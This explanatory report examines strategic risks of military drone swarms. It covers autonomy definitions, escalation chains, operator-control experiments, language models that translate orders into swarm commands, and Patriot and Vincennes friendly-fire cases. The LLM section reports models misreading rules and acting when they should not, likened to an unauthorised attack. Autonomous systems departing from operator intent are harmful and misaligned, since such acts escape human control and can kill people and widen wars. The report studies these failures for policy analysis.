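# Strategic risks of swarm weapons: loss of operator control and conflict escalation

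## What swarm weapons are and how an unintended attack could widen a conflict

Swarm weapons are groups of uncrewed craft, in the air, on the water or under it, that communicate and adjust to each other to achieve a common goal. An operator steers the group rather than each machine. Armed forces want swarms because many cheap craft can search or attack on a scale that a few expensive ones cannot, and the group keeps operating after losing some craft. Their use in war is recent. In 2025 the national-security outlet The Cipher Brief, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, sending three to eight drones at a time against Russian positions.

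The strategic risk depends on how likely a swarm is to do something its operator did not intend, and on whether such an act could start a war between states or widen one already under way. An engineer might answer the first question with some confidence but have nothing useful to say about the second, because it depends on what frightened governments do with poor information.

### Swarms, mass attacks and single autonomous drones

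Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, defines a swarm by its internal communication and coordination, so twenty drones flying at the same time are a swarm only if they coordinate. Under the test Kallenborn (2020) proposes in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, even drones many miles apart belong to one swarm if they serve the same objective and share information that changes what each of them does. Kallenborn also distinguishes swarms from swarming, the tactic of attacking from all directions at once, which Mongol horse archers used in the 12th and 13th centuries.

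Many drones launched together without communicating make an uncoordinated mass attack. The number of drones is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack is a swarm. People directed Ukraine's Spider Web operation of June 2025, which sent more than 100 drones against Russian air bases and looked like a swarm attack. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators chose the final targets on their screens, and onboard software helped a drone finish its flight if the radio link failed. Eight drones running Swarmer's software are closer to a swarm than Spider Web's drones were, although several experts who spoke to The Cipher Brief would reserve the term for groups that can also adapt to a changing battlefield.

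Kallenborn notes that a mass drone attack has no links between the drones for an enemy to jam and no group algorithm to exploit. A swarm has both, which creates a risk of failure that a mass attack doesn't have, because one false report passed from drone to drone may redirect the whole group.

Coordinating with other craft and choosing targets are separate abilities. Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and attack radar transmitters without help from an operator or other drones. A swarm might carry no weapons, and an armed swarm might attack only the ship that a person chose.

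### Four ways to organise a swarm

Verbruggen sorts swarms by how the craft get their tasks. Imagine twelve drones searching a stretch of sea for a missing boat.

- Under central control, one leader commands every craft. A computer on the mother ship cuts the sea into twelve strips and sends each drone to its own.
- In a hierarchy, orders pass down through layers. The computer gives three lead drones a third of the sea each, and each lead drone divides its share with three followers.
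- Under consensus, the craft settle the matter by a vote or an auction. One drone detects an oil slick, the others transmit bids calculated from their fuel and distance, and the drone with the best bid goes to look.
- Under emergent coordination, each craft responds only to its neighbours. Every drone keeps a set distance from the nearest one and heads for water that none has crossed, and an even search pattern forms although nobody drew it. Hungarian researchers have designed a 100-drone swarm along these lines, with no central controller and with rules borrowed from flocking animals.

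Many roboticists would not call the first two arrangements swarms. Writers on policy usually do, and the wider usage applies here.

Central planning finds a workable solution quickly, and people can predict the result more easily. But if an enemy destroys or jams the leader, the other craft have no plan. Consensus and emergent coordination do not depend on a leader and need less radio traffic, so they appeal to armies that expect jamming. However, each craft then acts on what it can detect nearby, without a view of the whole swarm.

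Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole group that arises from interactions among its members and that nobody programmed into any one of them. The even search pattern is a welcome example, but a swarm could also drift across a border because each craft is holding its position relative to the next. Whether emergent behaviour is welcome depends on the operator's intent, meaning what the person responsible for the swarm wants it to do and not do. Checking each craft separately does not establish how the group will behave, which is one of several reasons why control can fail.

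### Who chooses the target

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The US categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the machine is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). They come from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). In June 2026, the White House ordered a revision of the directive. Under the 2023 text, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, but it may navigate, track, decide when to fire and home in by itself.

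Public debate more often describes human control in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve each attack, a human on the loop watches and can stop an attack, and a human out of the loop has no part once the system is running. Just Security roughly matches the first position to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The third roughly corresponds to an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises. Before the Pentagon revised its policy in 2023, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pointed out that US defence policy never used the phrase "human in the loop" and did not ban autonomous weapons.

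The same drone can operate under different levels of human control. The US company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target. That requirement puts the operator in the loop by choice, not technical necessity. A state that sees such a drone approaching cannot tell which level of control its owner has chosen.

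Swarms also blur the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a general class such as a model of tank. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets. The weapon may have changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous during the flight, even though no component malfunctioned.

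Analysts disagree about whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous weapon. Just Security describes Russia's V2U, a drone deployed in February 2025, as reportedly able to find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. CSIS means a machine that receives a goal and works out everything else, including its route and method of attack. The Pentagon's definition requires only that a weapon select and engage targets by itself, which even the old Harpy arguably does. The Pentagon's broader definition is the relevant one for the risk of an unintended attack, because a weapon can hit the wrong ship without being able to plan its own route or method of attack.

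### Deterrence, escalation and crisis stability

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that the costs and risks of an action outweigh its benefits. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) applies this classic definition, by the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke, to autonomous weapons. A state can deter an attack by threatening punishment or by showing that the attack would fail, which strategists call denial. Neither method can deter a malfunction, because nobody chooses it, though deterrence may still restrain the government that has to decide how to respond to one.

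Escalation is any increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, distinguishes vertical escalation, where violence intensifies, from horizontal escalation, where it spreads to new places or new domains such as space. Whether an act counts as escalation depends partly on how the adversary sees it. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study, describes the thresholds that states care about as subjective, sometimes fluid, and hard to guess beyond obvious cases such as an attack on the homeland.

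The RAND study distinguishes three mechanisms of escalation. In deliberate escalation, a state raises the stakes on purpose, to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a warning. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on purpose but doesn't consider the action escalatory, while its enemy does. Accidental escalation begins with a mistake, such as bombing the wrong target or straying over a boundary, or with leaders who fail to control their forces.

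Here, accidental escalation starts from an act nobody ordered, such as a malfunction or a mistaken attack. Inadvertent escalation starts when one side acts deliberately but misjudges the effect on its adversary. Unintended escalation covers both. Other writers do not always distinguish "accidental" from "inadvertent" in this way. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* appears to use "inadvertent" for wars that break out without policymakers' authorisation, which would often be accidental in RAND's terms.

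The labels describe only how a sequence starts. If a swarm sinks a foreign patrol boat because of a software fault, and the other state bombs the swarm's base in return, the escalation is accidental in origin even though someone ordered the bombing. RAND recommends making thresholds clear on all sides to address inadvertent escalation. For accidents, it recommends discipline through rules for the use of force, training, and firm command. Sailors and pilots can learn such rules, but for a swarm, people have to translate them into software and into limits on where and how long it operates.

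Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis feels pressed to strike first. It can fail even when both governments would prefer peace, because a side that expects to lose its weapons in an opening attack has a reason to use them early. RAND describes this "use-or-lose" pressure in new nuclear powers, which at first lack a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. When crisis stability is weak, governments may mistake an accident for the start of an attack, even if they would have settled it by telephone in calmer times.

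### How a stray swarm could lead to a wider war

For an unintended act by a swarm to widen a conflict, a chain of five events has to run to its end:

1. The swarm departs from its operator's intent.
2. The act harms or alarms another state.
3. That state reads the act as deliberate.
4. It responds.
5. The first side cannot or will not stop the exchange.

In a hypothetical incident, Northland's navy sends twelve armed uncrewed boats into a disputed strait to watch a suspected smuggler, with orders to hold fire and stay inside a marked area. A coastguard cutter from Southland approaches in fog, and the boats lose contact with their operator.

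The incident could end at several stages, and a wider conflict would follow only if it ended at none of them. Most likely the boats stop and wait, as their designers planned. If they leave the marked area instead, they may circle in empty water until the fuel runs out, and Southland never hears about it. If they surround the cutter and one of them opens fire, killing three of the crew, Northland's defence minister can telephone within the hour and offer the control logs. Southland's officers may then conclude that the boats malfunctioned, because a planned attack would probably have hit the two larger ships nearby as well. If they do not believe the minister, Southland's cabinet can still decide that a war would be worse than losing the cutter and demand compensation. And if the cabinet orders the air force to sink all twelve boats, Northland can accept the loss and keep its other ships in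 port.

The probability that one sortie ends in a wider conflict is therefore a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each term after the first is the chance of that event given that the earlier ones have happened. If, for illustration, each of the last four happens half the time, one departure in 16 leads to an exchange that nobody stops. If each happens one time in ten, the figure is one in 10,000. Nobody has measured these numbers, and the result depends heavily on them. Several can also rise together in a crisis, when more swarms are on patrol, commanders are more suspicious and governments are more afraid of looking weak. A rate taken from quiet years would then understate the danger during a crisis.

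Verbruggen argues that if operators struggle to tell what their own swarm is doing, an adversary will find it harder still, and probably cannot tell whether the craft carry weapons or cameras. This uncertainty makes the adversary more likely to assume hostile intent. The conflict can also be hard to stop because, as HCSS observes, once a crisis has begun, not losing becomes a goal in itself, whatever the original stakes.

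Escalation can also begin without the first event in the chain. In inadvertent escalation, a swarm does exactly what its operator wants, such as mapping the seabed close to a naval base, but still alarms the neighbouring state into responding. The later events are the same, so perfect control over swarms would not remove the whole risk. A state may also retaliate for what it accepts was an accident, because its public is angry or because it holds the owner responsible for reckless deployment.

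No known war began with a swarm acting against its operator's intent, but this is weak reassurance because swarms have had so few chances to start one. As recently as 2019, Verbruggen expected operational military swarms to be decades away. Ukraine already uses them, but in a full-scale war, where a stray strike on Russian troops would hardly stand out, let alone start a conflict. Secrecy also limits the evidence, since Washington and Beijing closely guard the development and testing of their autonomous weapons, according to Sacks. Even without swarms, few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorisation, according to the MIT Center for International Studies. That rarity is evidence that governments usually find a way to avoid war, but it comes from incidents in which people were at the controls.

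The evidence therefore has to come from several kinds of sources, each covering part of the question. Engineering studies, accidents with older automated weapons and combat use mostly help show whether a swarm will depart from its operator's intent and what harm it might do. Real crises over uncrewed craft show how governments interpret and respond to an incident, but those incidents usually involved a single remotely piloted machine. Deterrence theory and war games can cover both sides' decisions, but they have to assume or simulate the fear that would drive those decisions.

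## Engineering studies of how well people can control a swarm

Engineers can test in a laboratory whether a swarm does what its operator wants. They typically give volunteers a simulated swarm and a task, then measure how well the swarm performs and how hard the volunteers find the work. None of the experiments described here used live weapons, and most participants came from universities or the general public, so the results cannot be used to estimate the probability that an armed swarm will attack the wrong ship. They are more useful for showing where control fails, and newer technology has made some of those failures less likely.

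### Four means of control

Verbruggen describes four ways to control a swarm. Suppose the operator of Northland's twelve boats, from the hypothetical incident in the strait, wants them to back away from the coastguard cutter.

The operator might choose a pre-programmed behaviour, such as "withdraw", from a menu. In 2019 the US Naval Postgraduate School was developing "playbooks" of this kind, and Verbruggen expected them to become the most common method on the battlefield. The operator could also change a parameter, for example by shrinking the radius over which the boats spread out. Designers mostly set parameters during development, because the effect of changing them mid-mission is hard to predict.

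The operator could also take remote control of one boat and steer it away, leaving the others to follow or adjust. This works only if the radio link has little delay and the operator receives constant updates. Finally, the operator could alter the environment that the boats respond to, usually by adding objects that exist only in software, such as a virtual predator that the boats avoid or a beacon that attracts nearby boats. Beginners find this difficult because it requires a close understanding of how the swarm will react.

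Most of these methods act on the group only indirectly. Only the individual craft can receive orders, and the group's behaviour results from how each craft responds to signals, its neighbours and its surroundings. Even the menu is less direct than it looks. Programmers usually create an item such as "withdraw" by adjusting the rules for single craft and rerunning the experiment until the group behaves roughly as they want. They rarely derive it from a formal description of what the group should do. The finished item reflects what its designers had in mind, which may not suit an operator in a foggy strait with a foreign cutter close by.

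Craig Reynolds's flocking model of 1987 shows how indirect this control is. Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, used a version in which each member of a simulated flock keeps updating its own velocity:

new velocity = old velocity + w₁S + w₂A + w₃C + w₄R

S pushes the member away from close neighbours, A turns it to match their velocity, C pulls it towards their average position, and R pushes it away from a helper robot that the operator controls. The weights w₁ to w₄ set the strength of each effect. No term describes the shape, position or destination of the whole flock, so an operator who wants the flock to pass through a gate has to move the helper and see how the flock responds.

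In the experiment, 24 participants wearing virtual-reality headsets had 90 seconds per trial to use the helper to drive 25 flock members into a pen. In some trials they moved the helper with a joystick. In others they pressed buttons for commands modelled on those that shepherds give to sheepdogs, such as "circle left" and "drive", and software worked out the helper's path. Participants penned about 20 of the 25 with the commands and about 10 with the joystick. They also rated the commands as less work (9.7 versus 11.9 on a 21-point scale). Ten of the 24 still preferred the joystick, and one of them said this was because they wanted to keep control of the helper at all times.

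The result supports leaving detailed movement to software, although the flock represented wild animals that nobody can program. The operator of a military swarm, by contrast, can also send signals to the craft. In other respects the simulation was easier than a real mission, because it had no radio delay and the software always knew where every flock member was. Flocks whose members were weakly drawn to their neighbours still broke into smaller groups, and participants penned fewer of them with either method.

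### Keeping track of a growing group

Each craft added to a swarm gives the operator more to watch and can interact with every craft already there. Engineers call the number of robots one person can supervise to a required standard "fan-out". According to Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, fan-out varies so much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour that no single safe number exists.

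Their own experiments tested the effect of changing the number of drones. In two online studies, 34 participants watched seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones flying across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants then reported its colour and rated their mental workload. Accuracy hardly changed when the swarm grew or shrank by two drones from one clip to the next, but after a small decrease participants tended to report a higher workload than when the size had stayed the same, as if the strain of the larger group had carried over. Changes of eight drones or more had a clearer effect on accuracy, which fell after increases and rose after decreases.

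An operator whose swarm suddenly gains a second group may therefore miss things at first. The size of this effect in real operations is unknown. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software can easily report a missing drone. An operator would spend more time giving the swarm tasks and dealing with unexpected problems.

When automation leaves operators only to supervise, they tire less quickly, but they get bored and their attention drifts. If something goes wrong, they need time to work out what the machines are doing before they can step in. In the strait, twelve boats could surround a cutter in that time.

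Operators also struggle to assess a swarm's state accurately. According to Verbruggen, they tend to judge a swarm by its visible features, such as its shape, which do not always indicate how well it is performing. In a swarm that coordinates by consensus, people cannot readily see an agreement forming. For example, twelve drones might fly in a neat line while their votes converge on the wrong stretch of sea, and the operator would have no reason to intervene until the drones turned.

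### Delayed signals and badly timed commands

Swarms have less radio capacity per craft than most other uncrewed systems, and their signals take longer to arrive. If the craft report through a leader, each relay adds delay. The operator then acts on outdated information, and the swarm has changed further by the time the command arrives.

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, measured how much this matters. They asked 21 participants to guide 40 simulated robots around a square 100 metres wide that contained 40 hidden targets. The group scored a target only when at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm was of little use. Each participant did the task three times:

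| Condition | Average targets found | Average heading commands sent |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 |
| Ten-second delay each way | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Same delay, with a display predicting the robots' positions | 18.9 | 18.9 |

The delay clearly hurt performance. With the predictive display, the number of targets did not differ significantly from the number without delay, although an experiment with 21 people may be too small to detect a modest difference. The display extended each robot's path in a straight line at constant speed, a method that would be less reliable for craft reacting to an opponent.

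The same experiment provided evidence for what Walker and colleagues call neglect benevolence, the idea that it can be better to leave a swarm alone for a while than to send another command. Their robots misread each heading by a random amount, then corrected themselves by repeatedly averaging their headings with their neighbours'.

For example, suppose an operator orders three boats in a row to head north, but the left boat heads 40 degrees east of north, the middle one 10 degrees west and the right one 30 degrees west. In each round that follows, every boat takes the average of its own heading and those of the boats next to it. The gap between the outer boats' headings halves each round, from 70 degrees to 35, then 17.5, then less than nine. If nobody interferes, all three boats settle about one degree west of north. If an impatient operator repeats the order after the first round, every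 boat misreads it again and the group may scatter.

In the experiment, participants who faced a delay sent fewer heading commands, and their robots stayed better connected. This supports the idea that waiting helps a swarm hold together, but it does not show that waiting improves the whole mission, since the same participants found fewer targets than they did without the delay. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) provided stronger theoretical support in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, where they proved that the effect exists for a class of mathematically simple systems and gave a method for calculating the best moment to send a command. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* that people can learn to come close to that moment, especially with a display that shows the swarm's progress towards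 agreement.

Training and better displays can therefore reduce the problem, but waiting is harder in a crisis. An officer who sees armed boats closing on a foreign cutter will want to keep sending orders until something changes, and repeated orders to regroup can fragment a swarm that is already partly split. An order to stop or hold fire should be more dependable, because each craft can carry it out without coordinating with its neighbours, but the order still has to reach them. Verbruggen also cites researchers who doubt that an operator could always abort the mission of a swarm that had begun to act dangerously.

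### Behaviour that tests of single craft do not reveal

Before a weapon enters service, engineers try to verify that it meets its specification and validate that it serves its purpose. They can do both for a single craft, but in Verbruggen's review those results did not apply to the whole swarm.

Mathematical models of the whole group did not solve this either. They often failed in practice because signals arrive at different times, no craft has complete information, and designers add some randomness to keep the craft from all doing the same thing at once. Engineers cannot test every possibility except in the smallest groups. Even if each craft can only be searching or returning to base, 20 craft have more than a million possible combinations. When something goes wrong, engineers may be unable to recreate the conditions that caused it.

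Verbruggen was describing the field as it stood in 2019, mostly from tests in simulations and tidy laboratories, and did not consider the problem unsolvable. Later work with a large swarm gives some reason for optimism. Brown (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, studied an effort to launch up to 250 air and ground vehicles from a small area. Vehicles got in each other's way and could not complete their tasks, a problem that no test of a single vehicle would expose. Brown used simulations to look for ways to reduce the congestion before the final exercise, and afterwards used the mission plan to check whether simulation was a valid way to study it. Simulation can thus reveal group-level problems that engineers know to look for, but it is harder to catch problems that nobody considered, such as an unforeseen cause of a swarm drifting across a border.

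Removing all emergent behaviour would remove much of what makes swarms attractive. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) argues that robot swarms modelled on animals inherit the risks of natural swarms along with their abilities. The local reactions that let a swarm get around an unexpected obstacle can also produce movements its commander did not want. Hälterlein finds that military thinking is moving towards looser, less centralised command, in the hope of keeping the adaptability while limiting the danger.

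### One wrong attack or a hundred at once

Suppose that each craft in an armed swarm has a probability of 0.001 of making a wrong attack during a mission. The number is only an illustration. If the craft fail independently, for instance because a different sensor breaks on each, the chance of at least one wrong attack by a swarm of N craft is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

A fault that would be rare in a single weapon has about a 9.5% chance of occurring in a swarm of 100 craft and a 63% chance in a swarm of 1,000.

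Now suppose that the same 0.001 comes from one fault that all the craft share, such as a software error that makes a type of fishing boat register as a warship. The chance of any wrong attack in a mission stays at 0.001 however large the swarm is, but if the fault occurs, every craft makes the same error. The average number of wrong attacks per mission is the same in both cases, but a shared fault makes a large number in one mission much more likely. For 1,000 craft, the chance of ten or more wrong attacks in one mission is roughly one in ten million if the faults are independent, while the chance of 1,000 wrong attacks is one in 1,000 if the fault is shared.

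The shared fault usually matters more for escalation. In the strait, Southland's evidence of a malfunction was that the two larger ships were left unharmed. If all twelve boats fire on every ship within range, Southland loses that evidence, more people die, and the operator has no chance to halt the mission after the first mistake.

How much more a mass attack matters than a single stray shot depends on the political situation. With 100 craft, independent faults produce a wrong attack about 95 times as often as a shared fault does, so the shared fault is the greater danger only if the resulting mass attack is more than 95 times as likely to widen the conflict as a stray shot. If a mass attack widens the conflict one time in two, the shared fault is the greater danger when a stray shot does so one time in 1,000, but not when it does so one time in 100. The rare mass failure is therefore the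 main danger when governments are calm enough to settle single incidents, but the frequent small errors may be more dangerous in a crisis so tense that one shot could start the fighting.

Real swarms lie somewhere between the two cases, but their design makes shared faults more likely, because the craft often run the same software and a false report can spread from one to the rest.

Shared faults are also much harder to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 0.001, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error. If faults are independent, 30 missions of 100 craft provide 3,000 trials. But each mission tests for a shared fault only once, however many craft take part, so testers would need 3,000 missions under conditions that resemble a real confrontation.

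### What larger field trials have shown

The Pentagon's research agency DARPA tested much larger swarms in a programme called OFFSET. At its final exercise, in November 2021, one team's swarm had up to 139 aerial and 44 ground vehicles, plus as many as 100 virtual ones, in a mock town at Fort Campbell. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. A commander in a virtual-reality headset typically directed groups of vehicles by choosing tactics such as "surveil this building". In an account published by Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to an American football quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

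The team estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, using heart rate, breathing, speech and other signs. The estimate exceeded the overload threshold in 3.2% of 12,181 readings, or about half an hour in total, but the commanders still completed their missions. This is an advance on the outdoor demonstrations of a few years earlier, which used smaller swarms or simpler surroundings.

Adams and colleagues showed that one well-trained person can keep more than 100 vehicles busy on useful tasks, but their study is weaker evidence about control over an armed swarm. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. A central program, the dispatcher, could choose which vehicles would carry out each tactic, while other team members watched for safety problems and changed batteries. The headset left no room for an eye tracker,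 so visual workload was estimated with a model, not measured. Most importantly for target selection, printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives. The vehicles had to read a code on a flat surface, which is far easier than telling a fishing boat from a warship in fog. The study does not show whether a commander would notice in time that a vehicle had selected the wrong target.

The Pentagon wants ordinary troops to be able to control swarms. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch-based instructions into machine actions (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Breaking Defense (2026) described the planned software as AI that translates plain English into detailed machine commands. It would replace a model in which each drone needs at least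 one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks. By 19 November the programme had moved forward, with the aim of letting one person direct a mixed fleet of vehicles, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

### Turning spoken orders into swarm commands

In 2019 Verbruggen wrote that machines could not understand meaning, and that experts disagreed about whether they would grasp an operator's intent in the foreseeable future. Large language models have changed that, because an operator can now describe a mission in a sentence and have a model break it down into steps for each drone.

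*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns a single written instruction into a search mission for a group of drones. In 255 simulated missions using three different underlying models, the drones found the incident they were looking for 95.7% of the time and failed to find it in 11 missions. The developers still planned to test the system on real drones and to study how well people detect its errors.

*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tested six language models that each directed ten simulated drones. Developers have since released stronger models, so the success rates are out of date, but the mistakes show what can go wrong between an order and its execution. Each model attempted each mission ten times. When the drones had to cover a rectangular area, with a planning tool to help, GLM 4.7 succeeded every time. GPT 5.2 succeeded only twice, largely because it often failed to land and disarm all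 the drones after sending them to the right places. When the drones had to form a star along paths that were likely to cross, the best model succeeded in six of its ten attempts, and some attempts ended in collisions.

In another mission, the drones collected readings from four sensors, and the model had to turn on irrigation if the average humidity was below 57% or the temperature above 30°C. GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each obtained all the readings in nine of ten attempts but made the right decision in only four. GPT 5.2 tended to irrigate when it should not have, while DeepSeek V3.2 tended to do nothing when it should have acted. In an armed swarm, the equivalent of GPT 5.2's error would be an attack that the rules did not allow, despite correct sensor readings.

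Ten successes in ten attempts are also limited evidence of reliability, because a system that fails one time in four would still succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time. These experiments can show that a method works in principle, but they are far too small to detect an error rate of one in 1,000.

Engineers can put checks between a language model and the craft. In *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026), a safety filter screened the operator's command before a small language model arranged approved actions, such as "avoid obstacle" or "form a line", into a plan. A separate program then rejected any plan that contained an unapproved action or broke the required format. On 50 test commands, the specially trained model produced acceptable plans 72% of the time when given no examples and 98% when given two.

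A correctly formatted plan may still be wrong. If the operator asks the boats to withdraw and the model arranges approved actions into an advance, the format checker will accept the plan. Majeed and Majid did not measure the safety filter's performance separately, and they say that formally proving the swarm stays safe while running is future work.

Language models have reduced mental load, because the operator no longer has to translate an intention into many separate commands. They may also make the fixed menu less limiting, since an operator can ask for a combination of actions that no designer prepared, but this makes the result harder to test beforehand. Language models also introduce the possibility of a misinterpreted order, which would reach every craft at once. They do not by themselves solve radio delay or jamming, and a clearly worded order sent at the wrong moment can still break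 up a swarm. They also do not make emergent behaviour predictable, because the craft still react to each other after they receive the plan.

### Central control and narrow missions

A defender of military swarms could accept most of these findings but argue that they apply only to some kinds of swarm. Verbruggen's most serious concerns are about decentralised swarms, above all those that rely on emergent coordination. If one computer plans every movement, engineers can examine the plan before launch. A narrow mission also helps. Twelve drones that can only photograph a marked stretch of empty sea will meet fewer situations than twelve that may pursue any suspicious vessel, so testers can cover a larger share of them. Limiting where and how long a swarm operates helps for the same reason.

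This argument holds for many peacetime tasks, and OFFSET's dispatcher shows that partly centralised control can work with well over 100 vehicles. But centralised control makes a swarm less resilient. The OFFSET vehicles needed a clear line of sight to a base station, so they sometimes lost contact, and communications failures disrupted some shifts even though no enemy was trying to jam them. Central planning also needs more computing power as the swarm grows, and orders take longer to reach every craft.

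Designers can program the craft to stop if the link fails in a real confrontation, which is predictable but lets an opponent defeat the swarm by jamming the link. They can instead let the craft continue on their own, but this brings back the uncertainty that central control was meant to remove. Narrow missions also limit what a swarm can do, because drones confined to a marked stretch of sea cannot follow a missing boat that drifts out of it.

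Central control can also spread a single error to the whole swarm. If the central planner wrongly labels a foreign ship as a target, every craft receives that label, whereas in a decentralised swarm a few craft may misjudge what they detect while the others carry on correctly.

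## Past accidents with automated weapons and other fast automated systems

The experiments on swarm control used no live weapons, so evidence of automated weapons killing the wrong people has to come from older systems. Analysts most often cite the American Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, and the cruiser USS Vincennes, which destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988. They also cite the 2010 stock market "flash crash", in which rival trading programs reacted to each other faster than people could intervene.

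### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a computer and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army allowed it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of the defence.

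At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. On a Patriot crew's screen it appeared as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. Their equipment sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. When no answer came, they fired in self-defence. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

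The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found faults with both the battery and the aircraft. The battery's computer used criteria for anti-radiation missiles that covered the many types sold worldwide, not just the known Iraqi threat, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's identification equipment had failed, probably through a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them. The Army had also trained the battery's crew to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

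Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire without a second check. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley argues that the missile's own seeker found the jet while searching for the nonexistent target. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, considers this possible but not established.

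In both cases the machine made the first mistake, but the human mistakes differed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification, an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The officer in the second case also believed a false track, but the fatal error was not knowing, or not remembering, what the order would do. Better training in questioning the machine's output might prevent the first mistake, but preventing the second requires controls that make the weapon's current mode obvious.

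According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of other air traffic. The job also encourages inattention. A general quoted by Hawley described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The shootdowns ended when the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This effectively took the batteries out of the war, which did no harm only because there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept. A day after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot had also fired on a Patriot radar from the same coalition after it locked on to the aircraft. The radar was destroyed, but nobody was killed. According to the Defense Science Board (2005),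 a committee that advises the Pentagon, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one.

The Patriot's safety record looks much worse when measured per engagement than per encounter with a friendly aircraft. Friendly fire made up 18% of Patriot engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries, so the Defense Science Board put the possible encounters in the millions. If there were two million, the batteries shot down a friendly aircraft about once in a million encounters. Confirming such a low rate before a war, with the 95% confidence used earlier, would take about three million trials without an error.

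### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers, weapons and displays. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes, largely from the ship's data tapes.

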